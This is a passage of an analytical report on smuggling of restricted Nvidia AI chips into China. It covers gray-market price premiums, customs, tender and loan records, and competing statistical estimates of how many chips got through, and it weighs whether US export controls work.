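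Nvidia has called smuggling "a drop in the bucket" in a reply quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Epoch AI's estimate supports that description for the world's stock of AI computing power but not for China's, where smuggled chips make up a much larger share.

### What the premium measures

Epoch AI gives both an ordinary price and a resale price for two of the deals from 2024, and dividing the second by the first gives the gray-market premium:

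- In the $103 million deal, the roughly 2,000 chips would ordinarily have cost about $50 million, so the premium was about 2.1.
- Mike's 4,800 chips would ordinarily have cost $180 million and sold for $230 million, so the premium was about 1.3.

All three buyers paid nearly the same price per chip. The resale price was about $51,500 a chip in the first deal and $47,900 in the second, and the appliance company's order came to $50,000 a chip. The premium is larger in the first deal mainly because the ordinary price there is $25,000 a chip, compared with $37,500 in the second.

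The lower figure is close to what Hao Global paid. According to The Wire China, it first bought 60 H100 boards from Lenovo for $10.8 million, or $22,500 a chip if every board carried eight. But a board lacks a server's processors, memory and casing, and the businessman in the $103 million deal said he was shipping servers. If their ordinary price was $37,500 a chip, the price in his deal was about 1.4 times as high. A multiple of 1.3 to 1.4 is therefore probably a better guide to large deals in 2024 than 2.1. It also fits Grunewald and Fist's finding that smuggled chips that year were not much more expensive than legal ones in the United States.

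The premium has to cover costs that an ordinary sale would not have. Brokers and pass-through companies take a share, and the goods need extra freight and storage. Money is tied up while they travel, some shipments may be lost, and the people involved want to be paid for risking prison. Part of the premium may be ordinary tax rather than a cost of smuggling. China's standard value-added tax is 13 percent, which would account for almost half of Mike's markup if his price included it.

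The premium also limits the share of shipments a smuggler can lose before losing money. Suppose a trader pays for every shipment, loses a share *q* of them completely and sells the rest for *P* times the purchase price. With no other costs, the trader breaks even when *P* × (1 − *q*) = 1, so the highest loss rate they can bear is 1 − 1/*P*. For Mike's deal that is 22 percent, or 14 percent if other costs came to a tenth of the purchase price. Traders who expected to lose half their shipments could not have stayed in business at his prices unless their customers paid in advance and accepted the losses.

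A low premium is therefore fairly good evidence that goods were getting through once smugglers had bought them, but weaker evidence of how often honest sellers refuse to supply smugglers. A trader whose order is refused usually keeps their money and tries elsewhere, as Tommy Shad English allegedly did with his second Thai company. Frequent refusals would raise the premium only indirectly, by reducing the number of chips that reach the market.

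A low premium can also mean that few people want the goods. Buyers will not pay double for a smuggled chip if a legal one, a Chinese one or a rented server abroad is good enough. The market for smuggled B200s became quieter after Nvidia said in July 2025 that it would soon be able to sell the H20 in China again, although smuggling had become no easier or harder.

### Prices from 2024 to 2026

| Date | Eight-chip server | Price in China | Price in the US | Premium |
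|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | H100 | About $400,000 in large deals | About $300,000 | 1.3 |
| July 2025 | B200 | $420,000 to $490,000 | About $280,000 to $330,000, implied by the premium | 1.5 |
| Late 2025 | B300 | 4 million yuan ($590,000) | $500,000 | 1.2 |
| April 2026 | B300 | 7 million yuan ($1 million) | $550,000 | 1.9 |
| June 2026 | B300 | More than 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | About $550,000 in April | 2 |
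| November 2026 | B300 | Up to $3.4 million | About $570,000 to $680,000, implied by the premium | 5 to 6 |

Four anonymous industry sources gave Reuters the late 2025 and April 2026 prices (Pan, Mo and Chen, 2026). The June price comes from traders interviewed by the Financial Times, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*.

Pan and colleagues' sources said that prices rose sharply after prosecutors charged Liaw, Super Micro's co-founder, in March 2026 and a crackdown on smuggling reduced supply. Enforcement probably explains some of the increase, but nobody has shown how much. Demand was also growing very quickly, which could also have raised prices. Morgan Stanley reported that use of some leading Chinese AI models in February and March was as much as six or seven times its December level. Even the American price rose by 10 percent.

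Servers with A100s, which are about five years old, also tripled in price, to as much as $82,000, according to *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026). Many of these chips may have been in China since before the first controls, in which case their owners would have had no new smuggling costs to recover. The main cause of the increase is therefore likely to be a general shortage, which tighter enforcement may have made worse.

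The November figure comes from the Washington Post's visit to Shenzhen, reported in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026). It is the highest price a vendor quoted, and there is no sign that anyone paid it. A trader who could sell at five times the American price could lose four shipments out of five and still break even. Either getting servers into China had become extremely difficult, or the vendor was asking for much more than most customers would pay. Stan reports that sellers on the international market were meanwhile offering thousands of B300s originally meant for data centres that rent to Chinese companies. Servers therefore seem to have been easy to find outside China when Shenzhen vendors were asking the most for them.

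The clearest example of invoiced prices comes from Sharetronic, a company that sells and rents AI servers. Chinese tax records show that it sold 308 Super Micro and Dell servers with restricted chips to a Shenzhen subsidiary in May and June 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. It charged about $92 million, or $299,000 each, only slightly more than the $281,000 in the Earthmade order, which would be a remarkably low premium. Invoices are normally better evidence of prices than quotes are, but a company can charge its own subsidiary whatever it likes. These invoices are therefore stronger evidence that Sharetronic had the servers than of their market price.

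The controls raised prices more than they delayed access. Blackwell chips launched in December 2024, and Chinese distributors began selling B200s to data-centre suppliers in May 2025. Nvidia and its partners started shipping the B300 that September, and it had a going price in China before the end of the year. A buyer with enough money could get the newest chip roughly three to five months after its release, though probably only in limited numbers.

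### Repairs, warranties and rentals

Nvidia refuses to service smuggled chips and argues that building a data centre with them makes little technical or financial sense. Traders have tried to provide support themselves. Lee and Li report in *Nvidia's flagship chips pour into China via gray channels* that some traders in the 2025 investigation offered testing and after-sales support. A trader's promise of support is worth less than a manufacturer's warranty, because the trader may have no spare parts and may not be in business a year later.

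Independent repair shops offer another option. For *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), the hardware review outlet Gamers Nexus visited some in China that salvage components from dead boards. Repair firms in Shenzhen said they serviced up to 500 smuggled Nvidia chips a month, according to *Over $1 Billion of Nvidia AI Chips Smuggled Into China*, from the news aggregator Particle.news. The firms may be overstating their business. But a repair trade needs a steady supply of broken chips, which suggests that smuggled chips are in regular use and not just advertised.

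The lack of a warranty probably matters most to large buyers. When thousands of chips work together to train one model, a few failures can interrupt the whole job, so the operator needs replacements quickly. A buyer with two servers can keep using one while the other is away for repair.

Customers can also leave the repairs to someone else by renting. In April 2026 a B300 server in China rented for up to 190,000 yuan (about $28,000) a month on a one-year contract. A year's rent came to about a third of the purchase price, and the owner had to find the server, keep it running and bear the loss if it failed. Renting also suited large Chinese technology companies, many of which avoided having Nvidia hardware on their books for fear of US sanctions, according to Pan and colleagues. That fear is another burden imposed by the controls, but chip resale prices do not reflect it.

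## Customs, tender and ownership records

Chinese universities publish details of what they buy, importers describe their goods to customs officers, and companies tell registries who owns them. Investigators can search these records for Nvidia chips. The people who wrote them were not trying to describe smuggling, so they had less reason than a trader to exaggerate it, but careful smugglers keep the chips out of such records.

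For its September 2026 report *Covert Compute*, the Washington non-profit C4ADS combined Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records. It searched contracts and shipping records for explicit mentions of restricted chips, and traced who owned the companies involved. It identified three routes to China: purchases by universities and research institutes, shipments through other Asian countries, and imports by companies whose complicated ownership may conceal a Chinese parent.

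### What a Chinese tender can prove

In *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, C4ADS found Chinese universities and institutes in at least six cities buying 56 chips, under contracts dated between July 1, 2025 and January 15, 2026. C4ADS says many of the chips were a small part of orders worth millions of dollars, and the sellers were often regional companies that Nvidia had not authorised. For example, a research institute under China's industry ministry bought four A100s from a subsidiary of the state-linked Tsinghua Unigroup. Shanghai Maritime University asked for two A800s and ten gaming cards to control a container terminal remotely, but it had not yet awarded the contract.

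A tender shows that a buyer wanted a chip, and an award shows that a seller promised to supply it. Neither proves delivery or shows when the chip entered China. The institute's four A100s could have entered China before October 2022, while exporting them there was still legal. In a 2024 report carried by the South China Morning Post, Reuters could not tell whether 11 little-known Chinese retailers that had won tenders were selling old stock. Nvidia replied that the tenders specified products that were widely available before the restrictions.

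Nvidia's objection is reasonable for the A100 and A800, though less so each year as old stock runs down. It does not hold for the H200, which had never been legally sold in China when a Chinese air force medical university sought eight of them in an August 2025 tender (Reuters, via LexisNexis). If a supplier filled the order that year, the chips almost certainly reached China in breach of US rules.

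Larger collections of tenders are strong evidence that the Chinese military wanted the chips, but they too are much weaker evidence of how many it got. The Wire China reported that the data company WireScreen had reviewed more than 3,800 Chinese military tenders from 2019 to 2025 and found 540 requests for specific models, nearly half of them for A100s and A800s. Some of those requests may date from years when the chips were legal to export. The Wire China separately found that at least 23 Chinese companies that Nvidia lists as partners had won bids to supply institutions on the Entity List or their labs, but the records did not show that every deal included Nvidia products.

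### Fifty shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia

C4ADS also identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Analysts can find such routes by looking for companies that import restricted chips and then export similar goods. C4ADS used this method in 2024, when it helped the New York Times search more than 100,000 procurement documents. It found a Vietnamese company that appeared to import servers containing restricted chips from Taiwan and had also exported similar hardware.

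In similar work, All Eyes on Wagner (2025), a group that investigates using public records, found a Mumbai company supplying A100s to several Malaysian firms, including a logistics company. It also found other Indian companies importing A100s from Nvidia's Singapore branch through Taiwan. The group had a Chengdu address for a Chinese buyer but could not find the company. Matching records this way depends mostly on company names, dates and descriptions of goods. It can show that chips of the same model entered and left a country, but without serial numbers it cannot prove they were the same chips.

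The 50 shipments averaged $268,000 each, roughly the price of one eight-chip server. At the price in the Earthmade order, the shipments would contain about 380 chips in total. Together with the universities' 56 chips, they would amount to less than 0.1% of Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggled computing capacity. The servers that Company-1 allegedly diverted in about three weeks were worth 38 times as much as the 50 shipments.

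C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, and it is easy to see why:

- It counted only chips that a document named. The New York shipping company that allegedly declared Nvidia hardware as "adapters" would not appear in a search for A100s.
- The contracts cover six and a half months and only public buyers. Private Chinese companies, which probably want most of the chips, do not have to publish their purchases.
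- Vietnam, India and Malaysia may stand out partly because analysts can get detailed trade records for them.

A Vietnamese exporter that sent restricted chips to Hong Kong may have been breaking only American law, in which case it had little reason to lie to Vietnamese customs. The shipments that C4ADS found may therefore come mostly from people who were careless or did not expect anyone in Washington to read the forms.

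Other official documents show larger numbers. Sharetronic's tax invoices alone listed 308 servers, or about 2,500 chips if each held eight. The small C4ADS totals reflect the documents it searched and are not evidence that little smuggling took place. They also cannot be scaled up to estimate total smuggling, because nobody knows what share of smugglers describe their goods honestly.

### The desert data centres

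The largest figure in these records is for planned installations. In July 2025, Bloomberg reported in *China wants to use 115,000 banned Nvidia chips* that Chinese companies intended to install more than 115,000 restricted chips in some three dozen data centres in the country's western deserts. Its reporters had read investment approvals, tenders and company filings, none of which explained how the companies would get the chips.

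Local governments in Xinjiang and neighbouring Qinghai approved 39 data-centre projects in the last three months of 2024, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*. By June 2025 at least seven were under construction or had won contracts to supply AI computing. One compound accounted for about 70 percent of the planned capacity. The plans called for H100s and H200s, which could not have come from old stock.

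People familiar with the US investigations told Bloomberg they knew of no smuggling network that could deliver more than 100,000 chips to one place. *China's Got Big Plans for AI* (2025), a Bloomberg podcast, reports that two senior Biden administration officials estimated that all of China had around 25,000 restricted chips, although most of the people Bloomberg asked said there was no agreed figure. The officials' estimate now looks far too low. If Epoch AI is even roughly right, China had received enough smuggled chips by the end of 2025 to fill the desert sites several times over.

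But there is no public evidence that the chips went there. Bloomberg found none in 2025. C4ADS's *Hardwired Repression* (2026) reports that Xinjiang government documents from 2024 and 2025 refer to American and Taiwanese technology in data-centre projects across the region, but it gives no count of restricted chips. In one of its two case studies, a vocational school that monitors its students, the chips in the contract were too weak to need a licence.

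Companies also have reasons to overstate such plans, since an ambitious proposal may help them get land, cheap electricity or loans. As with Megaspeed, electricity use would be a better test than more documents, because 115,000 chips would draw about 144 megawatts, not counting cooling.

### Chips pledged for loans

Loan documents are better evidence that chips have arrived, because a borrower who offers a server as security usually has to identify it. In November 2026 Bloomberg found one that included a serial number. The Chinese company Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged a rack of 72 Blackwell chips for a 96 million yuan ($14 million) loan, according to *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026). The rack was at a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang, Megaspeed's founder. Shuoyao describes its ties to Megaspeed as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation".

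Bloomberg looked up the serial number in a public warranty database and found that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company, had built the rack. Gigabyte would not name the first buyer, which would help show which sale diverted the rack. Investigators could also compare the serial number with Megaspeed's import papers. When a second company borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025, it described a Blackwell server and listed 32 H200 servers at the same site. Blackwell chips have always needed a licence for China, so they cannot be left over from a period of legal sales, as the A100s in university contracts could be.

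Financing papers described in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) also place 32 Super Micro servers with B300 chips in Qingyang, a computing hub in western China. The servers hold 256 chips, about 0.2 percent of the number in the desert plans, and Qingyang is outside Xinjiang and Qinghai. The owner, a drone distributor, borrowed 200 million yuan to buy them. The loan comes to 6.25 million yuan per server, which fits the 7 to 8 million yuan that traders quoted in spring and early summer 2026, since banks usually lend less than the full price.

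The papers also describe a 432 million yuan contract to rent the servers to Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models. Moonshot says the documents are inaccurate and that it has no business relationship with the servers' owner. A borrower can make a loan look safer by naming a famous customer, so the papers are better evidence that the servers exist than that Moonshot rented them. After Bloomberg asked for comment, Moonshot's name disappeared from the records. Journalists may find fewer such documents as companies learn that reporters read them.

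Some matches between records leave it unclear whether anyone broke a rule. According to EconoTimes' *Chinese Filings Link Nvidia Partner’s Dell Servers to Shanghai AI Firm* (2026), Bloomberg linked Dell servers bought by Aperia, a Singapore partner of Nvidia, to a Shanghai company that Alice Huang reportedly founded. The servers contained H800s, which Nvidia could sell in China until late 2023. Whether the transfer was legal depends on its date, and Bloomberg could not establish how the Shanghai company got the servers.

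### Chinese-owned buyers in California

Company records can also reveal a Chinese parent behind an American address. In November 2026, CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) identified two such Nvidia customers, RiCloud AI and Aivres. Some of the chips bought by Chinese-owned companies in the United States were later sold or leased to firms in Southeast Asia. The US government has not accused RiCloud AI or Aivres of wrongdoing, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *CBS News finds Nvidia sells top AI chips* (2026).

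Nvidia classifies its sales to RiCloud as American. RiCloud's parent, Yuxing InfoTech, is based in Shenzhen and listed in Hong Kong, so a seller could have found the connection in public filings. RiCloud became an Nvidia partner about ten weeks after it was incorporated, according to Faisal (2026), in *CBS Investigation*. Yuxing's chief executive has a degree from a Chinese military college, which may worry security officials but is not evidence that any chip was diverted.

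In 2026 RiCloud agreed to lease 300 B300 servers for $120 million to Agencia Comercial Spirits, a Taiwanese whisky importer. Agencia had made a profit of $609,000 in 2025, and its data-centre commitments for 2026 came to at least $488 million, about 800 times as much. It made them after Li Qiang, the chairman of RiCloud's parent company, Yuxing, also became Agencia's chairman, according to ChinaTechNews.com (2026). A seller trying to establish who would use the servers should therefore give little weight to Agencia's word alone.

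Aivres, a server maker, used to share the name of its Chinese parent, Inspur. It changed its name after BIS put Inspur group companies on the Entity List in March 2023. Aivres itself is not on the list, so screening by name would not stop a sale to it. A commentator quoted by Asia Times says Aivres is no longer a subsidiary of Inspur's listed company, so it is unclear who owns it now.

The New York Times calculated from trade records that Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion worth of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, including about $3 billion of computers with Blackwell chips. The servers went to Megaspeed and the Malaysian company Aolani, which provide computing to Alibaba and ByteDance. The total is more than 400 times the value of the 50 shipments C4ADS found, but it is declared trade with real cloud companies, and the records do not show that any of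 it went on to China.

The third route in *Covert Compute* also concerns ownership. C4ADS says Megaspeed's ultimate owners "may have ties" to China. If its ultimate parent is Chinese, the licence requirement would have covered its purchases from Aivres too. C4ADS also examined ownership records for a CBS News investigation, which used the Times's trade analysis. The three investigations share researchers and data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

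### Which steps broke the law

The records mix legal and illegal transactions, and the label "restricted" applies to the chip in all of them.

| Transaction | Position under US export rules before November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sale in California to a Chinese-owned company that will run the chips there | No licence needed |
| Export from California to a Malaysian cloud company | No licence needed, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China |
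| Rental of chips in Malaysia or Indonesia to a Chinese company | Generally legal |
| Shipment of the same chips from Malaysia to Hong Kong or mainland China | Illegal without a licence |
| Resale by a Chinese trader to a university in China | Not a crime in China; the breach came earlier, if the chip arrived without a licence that it needed |

Counting every Chinese user of restricted chips would overstate smuggling, because some rent the chips legally, and these rentals can be large. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. That is six times the estimated number in C4ADS's 50 shipments. Reuters also found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking restricted technology or cloud services in tenders from 2023 and 2024, according to ThePrint. Four of them named Amazon's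 cloud, which they used through Chinese intermediaries.

A single server could go through four of these steps: a sale in California, an export to Malaysia, a shipment to Hong Kong and a resale in Shenzhen. Only the shipment to Hong Kong would clearly be illegal. American sellers and officials keep records of the sale and the export, but those records would look the same if the server had stayed in Malaysia.

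## Estimates of how many chips got through

The public cases and records cannot be added up to get a total, because some describe the same chips, some of those chips may never have reached China, and nobody has found every scheme. Researchers have therefore turned to statistical models. Epoch AI published the most detailed one in April 2026. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

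It estimates that China had obtained roughly 1.2 million H100e from legal imports and its own factories. Smuggled chips would therefore make up about a third of the country's capacity at the median estimate, a fifth at the low end of the range and more than half at the high end.

The model is a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for each uncertain input from a range the researchers consider plausible, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. Epoch AI used two methods, one starting from known cases of diversion and the other from sellers in China. A smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so the two methods should give similar totals.

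### Starting from known cases

Epoch AI's list of cases covers about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Nearly 90 percent of that capacity comes from the servers sold to Company-1 and the chips missing at Megaspeed. The other cases, including Hao Global, ALX and Janford, account for only about 30,000 H100e.

Dividing the known amount of smuggling by the share that is detected gives an estimate of the total. If investigators and journalists find a quarter of all smuggling, for example, the total is four times what they have found. This estimate will be too high if some allegations are false or some chips never arrived, so Epoch AI allows for both. It assumes that between half and all of Company-1's $2.5 billion of servers were diverted, and between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. It then reduces all the amounts by about a fifth to account for false or exaggerated reports.

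Using the middle of each range, these discounts cut the 282,000 H100e to about 153,000.

| Detection rate | Total if every allegation is true | Total after the discounts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million H100e | 1.5 million H100e |
| 25% | 1.1 million H100e | 610,000 H100e |
| 80% | 350,000 H100e | 190,000 H100e |

The last column is close to the full model's estimate from the cases, which had a median of about 530,000 H100e and a 90 percent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

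Epoch AI gives the upper end of its detection range as 80 percent in the main text and 60 percent in a note. The published results fit 80 percent better. If the detection rate follows a lognormal distribution, the skewed curve that Epoch AI uses for the number of sellers, a range of 10 to 80 percent gives a median total of about 540,000 H100e and a lower end of about 180,000, almost exactly as published. A range of 10 to 60 percent gives about 620,000 and 240,000.

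However, the note gives a median detection rate of 24.5 percent, which matches a lognormal range of 10 to 60 percent (√(0.10 × 0.60) = 0.245). Epoch AI may have widened the range late and not updated the note. The choice of range makes little difference to the upper end of the estimate, which depends mostly on the 10 percent lower bound.

A bigger weakness is that the detection rate is based partly on figures for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent) rather than on evidence about chips. Epoch AI also applies the same rate to large and small schemes. A scheme that moves billions of dollars' worth of servers is probably easier to notice than a student with six chips. If so, investigators have already found more than a quarter of the large schemes, and the model overstates how much remains hidden.

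But later reporting suggests that investigators may have missed a very large scheme. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, cites a report in The Information based on two people who know Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive. They said she had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China. That is more chips than in all of Epoch AI's cases combined, although some of the chips in those cases may also be Megaspeed's. The allegation is anonymous, and Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling.

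The Megaspeed chips counted as missing may also be accounted for. According to Grunewald, Jensen Huang has said that Nvidia "counted every one". If he is right, the discounted total at a 25 percent detection rate falls by almost a third, from 610,000 to about 430,000 H100e.

### Starting from sellers in China

The second method multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. Typical values within those ranges, about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, give a total of 120,000 chips. Some buyers arrange their own smuggling, so Epoch AI assumed that sellers handle only about 82 percent of the trade, which raises the total in this example to about 146,000. The full model gives a higher total because it allows for a few very large sellers.

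The figures for 2025 are less certain because reporters published fewer counts of sellers that year. Epoch AI widened its range to between 20 and 200 sellers. For the months when the H20 was banned, it also allowed for a few sellers as large as Gate of the Era, moving chips at a rate of 40,000 a year.

This method gives a median of about 700,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The upper end is high because the errors multiply. If there were twice as many sellers as expected and each sold three times as much, the total would be six times as large.

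### Why the combined estimate is higher and narrower

Epoch AI combined the two methods by repeatedly drawing a random result from each and averaging the pair, with more weight on the result from the cases. The combined median is 660,000, which is higher than this weighting would suggest. The midpoint between the case-based figure of 530,000 and the other method's 700,000 is 615,000, and the extra weight on the cases should pull the answer below that.

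A smaller example shows how this happens. Suppose each method could give 200,000, 500,000 or 1.4 million, with equal probability. The median for each is 500,000. There are nine equally likely pairs of results, and their averages, in thousands, are 200, 350, 350, 500, 800, 800, 950, 950 and 1,400. The median of these averages is 800,000, because one high result pulls an average well above 500,000 even when the other result is low.

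The range also narrows because the average is extreme only when both methods give extreme results. In the example, each method has a one-in-three chance of giving 200,000, but the average has only a one-in-nine chance of being that high.

This narrowing is justified only if the two methods' errors are unrelated. Both of Epoch AI's methods depend heavily on journalism, and five cases appear in the evidence for both. If reporters missed most of the trade, both totals would be too low. The published range therefore probably understates the uncertainty.

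This matters most at the lower end. Epoch AI considers it almost certain that the total exceeds 300,000 H100e, and its combined range starts at 290,000. But the case method alone leaves roughly a one-in-five chance that the total is below 300,000.

### Two related estimates

Grunewald and Fist made an earlier estimate in June 2025 for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at about 140,000, with a 90 percent range of roughly 20,000 to 800,000. They modelled two routes. In one, shell companies buy small quantities from resellers. In the other, real cloud companies buy large quantities directly from Nvidia or server makers and send some of the chips to China.

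The second route resembles what prosecutors later alleged about Company-1 and what American officials suspect of Megaspeed. *AI chip smuggling into China*, a 2023 study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, had already discussed the possibility of a few cloud companies acting as fronts and buying chips in bulk.

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published later by the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates the total for both years at about 452,000 H100e, with a 90 percent range of 194,000 to 1.3 million.

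| Estimate | Period | Median | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips | Press reports and online listings |
| ChinaTalk | Mostly 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100e | The CNAS figure for 2024, plus press reports and the Super Micro case for 2025 |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100e | Indictments and press reports, plus CNAS's assumptions about sellers |

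The three medians share too much evidence to corroborate one another. ChinaTalk added its own estimate of 312,000 H100e for 2025 to the 140,000 chips from CNAS. Epoch AI also took its ranges for sellers in 2024 from CNAS. All three rely on many of the same newspaper investigations, so a mistake in those would affect them all.

ChinaTalk also counted each of the 140,000 chips as one H100e, although the CNAS model included weaker A100s. Epoch AI converts the CNAS figure to about 103,000 H100e, which would reduce ChinaTalk's total to 415,000. Most of the remaining difference comes from 2025, for which Epoch AI assumed that about half the smuggled chips were from the more powerful Blackwell generation.

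ChinaTalk acknowledges that its estimate is fragile. Its median for 2025 was 240,000 H100e, but it rose by 30 percent after news of the Super Micro indictment gave the public more information about the same smuggling.

A colleague at ChinaTalk separately estimated China's total computing capacity from the needs of its AI models and also arrived at about 2.8 million H100e, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. This match gives some support to the total but little to the smuggling figure, because doubling the smuggled amount would raise the total to about 3.3 million, still well inside ChinaTalk's range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

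### What trade data adds

Trade statistics provide a check that does not depend on reporters or prosecutors. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, another Epoch AI analysis. At $35,000 a chip, the $3.2 billion difference would pay for about 90,000 chips, or about a fifth of the 466,000 in Epoch AI's estimate.

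Gaps like this between countries' trade records can arise without smuggling. If a server is made in Malaysia and shipped to China through Hong Kong, China might record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong. The gap is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate, but it would also be consistent with an estimate half or twice as large.

The research firm SemiAnalysis believes the total is much larger. In *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) wrote in November that restricted Nvidia chips with a combined power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts had ended up in China. That could be up to 1.5 million chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*. If an eight-chip server draws 10 kilowatts, the total would be 1.2 million.

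Smuggling in 2026, which Epoch AI did not cover, could explain part of the difference from its figure. But for both Epoch AI's median and SemiAnalysis's figure to be right, smugglers would have had to bring in more than 700,000 chips between January and early November 2026. That is more than in the previous two years combined, at a time when gray-market prices were climbing steeply. It seems more likely that Epoch AI's median is too low, SemiAnalysis's figure is too high, or both.

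SemiAnalysis sells the data behind its figure, so outsiders cannot easily check it, but it has published some supporting evidence. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) found that China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it sent them, so most of this trade must have passed through other countries.

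The statistics include ordinary servers, which are legal to export. But servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia had an average price of $350,000 to $450,000, which is normal for an AI server and far too high for most others. Nanos and colleagues estimate that the trade visible in public statistics was worth about $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 a server, that would be 220,000 chips, less than a fifth of the 1.2 million. The public evidence therefore supports the claim that smuggling is extensive, but it does not support the full 1.5 gigawatts.

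### Whether the total is large or small

Critics of the controls and many people who want stricter ones see these totals as proof that the controls have failed. Kozlowskyj writes in *AI Chip Smuggling* (2026) that companies have systematically evaded the controls since 2022. Grunewald and Fist concluded that smuggling had probably reached a scale that "significantly undermines" American efforts to restrict China's access to advanced AI, but their median estimate was that smuggled chips made up only about 10 percent of the AI training capacity China acquired in 2024.

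A 2023 IAPS study, which predates the present dispute, suggested that smuggling more than 25,000 of the latest chips a year would partly defeat the controls, although it called this threshold somewhat arbitrary. The CNAS median estimate for 2024 is more than five times that threshold.

Nvidia disagrees, and called enforcement "rigorous and effective" after the Super Micro indictment, according to Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand*. The smuggled chips in Epoch AI's estimate make up only 3 percent of the world's capacity but a third of China's. China's share is high partly because the controls kept its legal imports down. If Washington allowed unlimited sales, smuggled chips would soon be a small share of China's capacity, even if all of them stayed in the country.

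The 660,000 H100e was about as much computing power as xAI, a leading American AI company, had at the end of 2025. But the smuggled chips were spread among many companies, universities and brokers, and Nvidia would not service them. ChinaTalk therefore doubts how much of this capacity is usable in large clusters.

A better test of the controls is to compare what China acquired with what it would have bought without them. China's share of Nvidia's revenue was about 22 percent before the first controls and fell to 13 percent by 2025, according to The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear*. If China had acquired 22 percent of the world's roughly 20 million H100 equivalents, it would have had 4.4 million from foreign suppliers. It had about 1.1 million, based on adding ChinaTalk's estimate of legal imports to Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips.

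That comparison is crude, because revenue is not the same as computing capacity and Chinese companies might not have spent as much as their American competitors even without the controls. ChinaTalk estimates that they also made up some of the difference by renting about a million H100e abroad. But even if the controls kept out only half of the missing 3.3 million, they kept out more than twice as much as smugglers brought in.

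Sales of the H20 allow a narrower comparison that does not require guessing how much Chinese companies would have spent without the controls. They paid almost $18 billion for about 1.5 million H20s, equal to about 220,000 H100e. At the ordinary 2024 prices of $25,000 to $37,500 a chip, the same money would have bought 480,000 to 720,000 H100s. By this measure, the controls deprived China of roughly 260,000 to 500,000 H100e on legal sales alone. The real loss was smaller, because the H20 has a lot of fast memory and runs finished AI models better than its H100e rating suggests.

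Chinese factories cannot easily make up the shortage. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that Huawei would produce only about 5 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and 2 percent in 2027, even under very generous assumptions.

IFP, a think tank that argues against selling stronger chips to China, estimates that with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would gain 31 times as much new computing power as China in 2026. If Washington allowed sales of the B30A, a reduced version of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the ratio would fall below four. If exports stayed banned but smuggling doubled the amount China obtained, the ratio would still be about 15 to one. By these estimates, a badly enforced ban would restrict China far more than allowing B30A sales would.

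Large-scale smuggling can be a sign that the controls are working, because companies do not usually pay double and risk losing their money for something they can easily buy elsewhere. Leland Miller, a member of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, told Axios that such schemes would not exist without "enormous desperation" for advanced chips in China.

Whether this counts as success depends on what the controls are for. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts that they will largely fail to slow Chinese AI, for several reasons including smuggling. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) notes that the US government has not decided what final outcome it wants.

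The reduction in China's purchases, however, is weak evidence that checks at the point of sale work. Smugglers probably never tried to buy most of the chips that China did not get. Nvidia stopped selling its best chips openly to companies such as Alibaba, and many large Chinese companies did not want to own smuggled hardware. The controls stopped those purchases without anyone having to detect a lie. Checks at the point of sale also have to stop buyers who are willing to lie, and the estimates of smuggled chips count only the chips those buyers obtained, not the attempts that failed.

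### The missing count of failed attempts

Calculating how often smugglers fail requires knowing how many chips they tried to buy or ship but did not get to China. If *S* is the number that got through and *F* the number that did not, the share stopped is *F* / (*F* + *S*).

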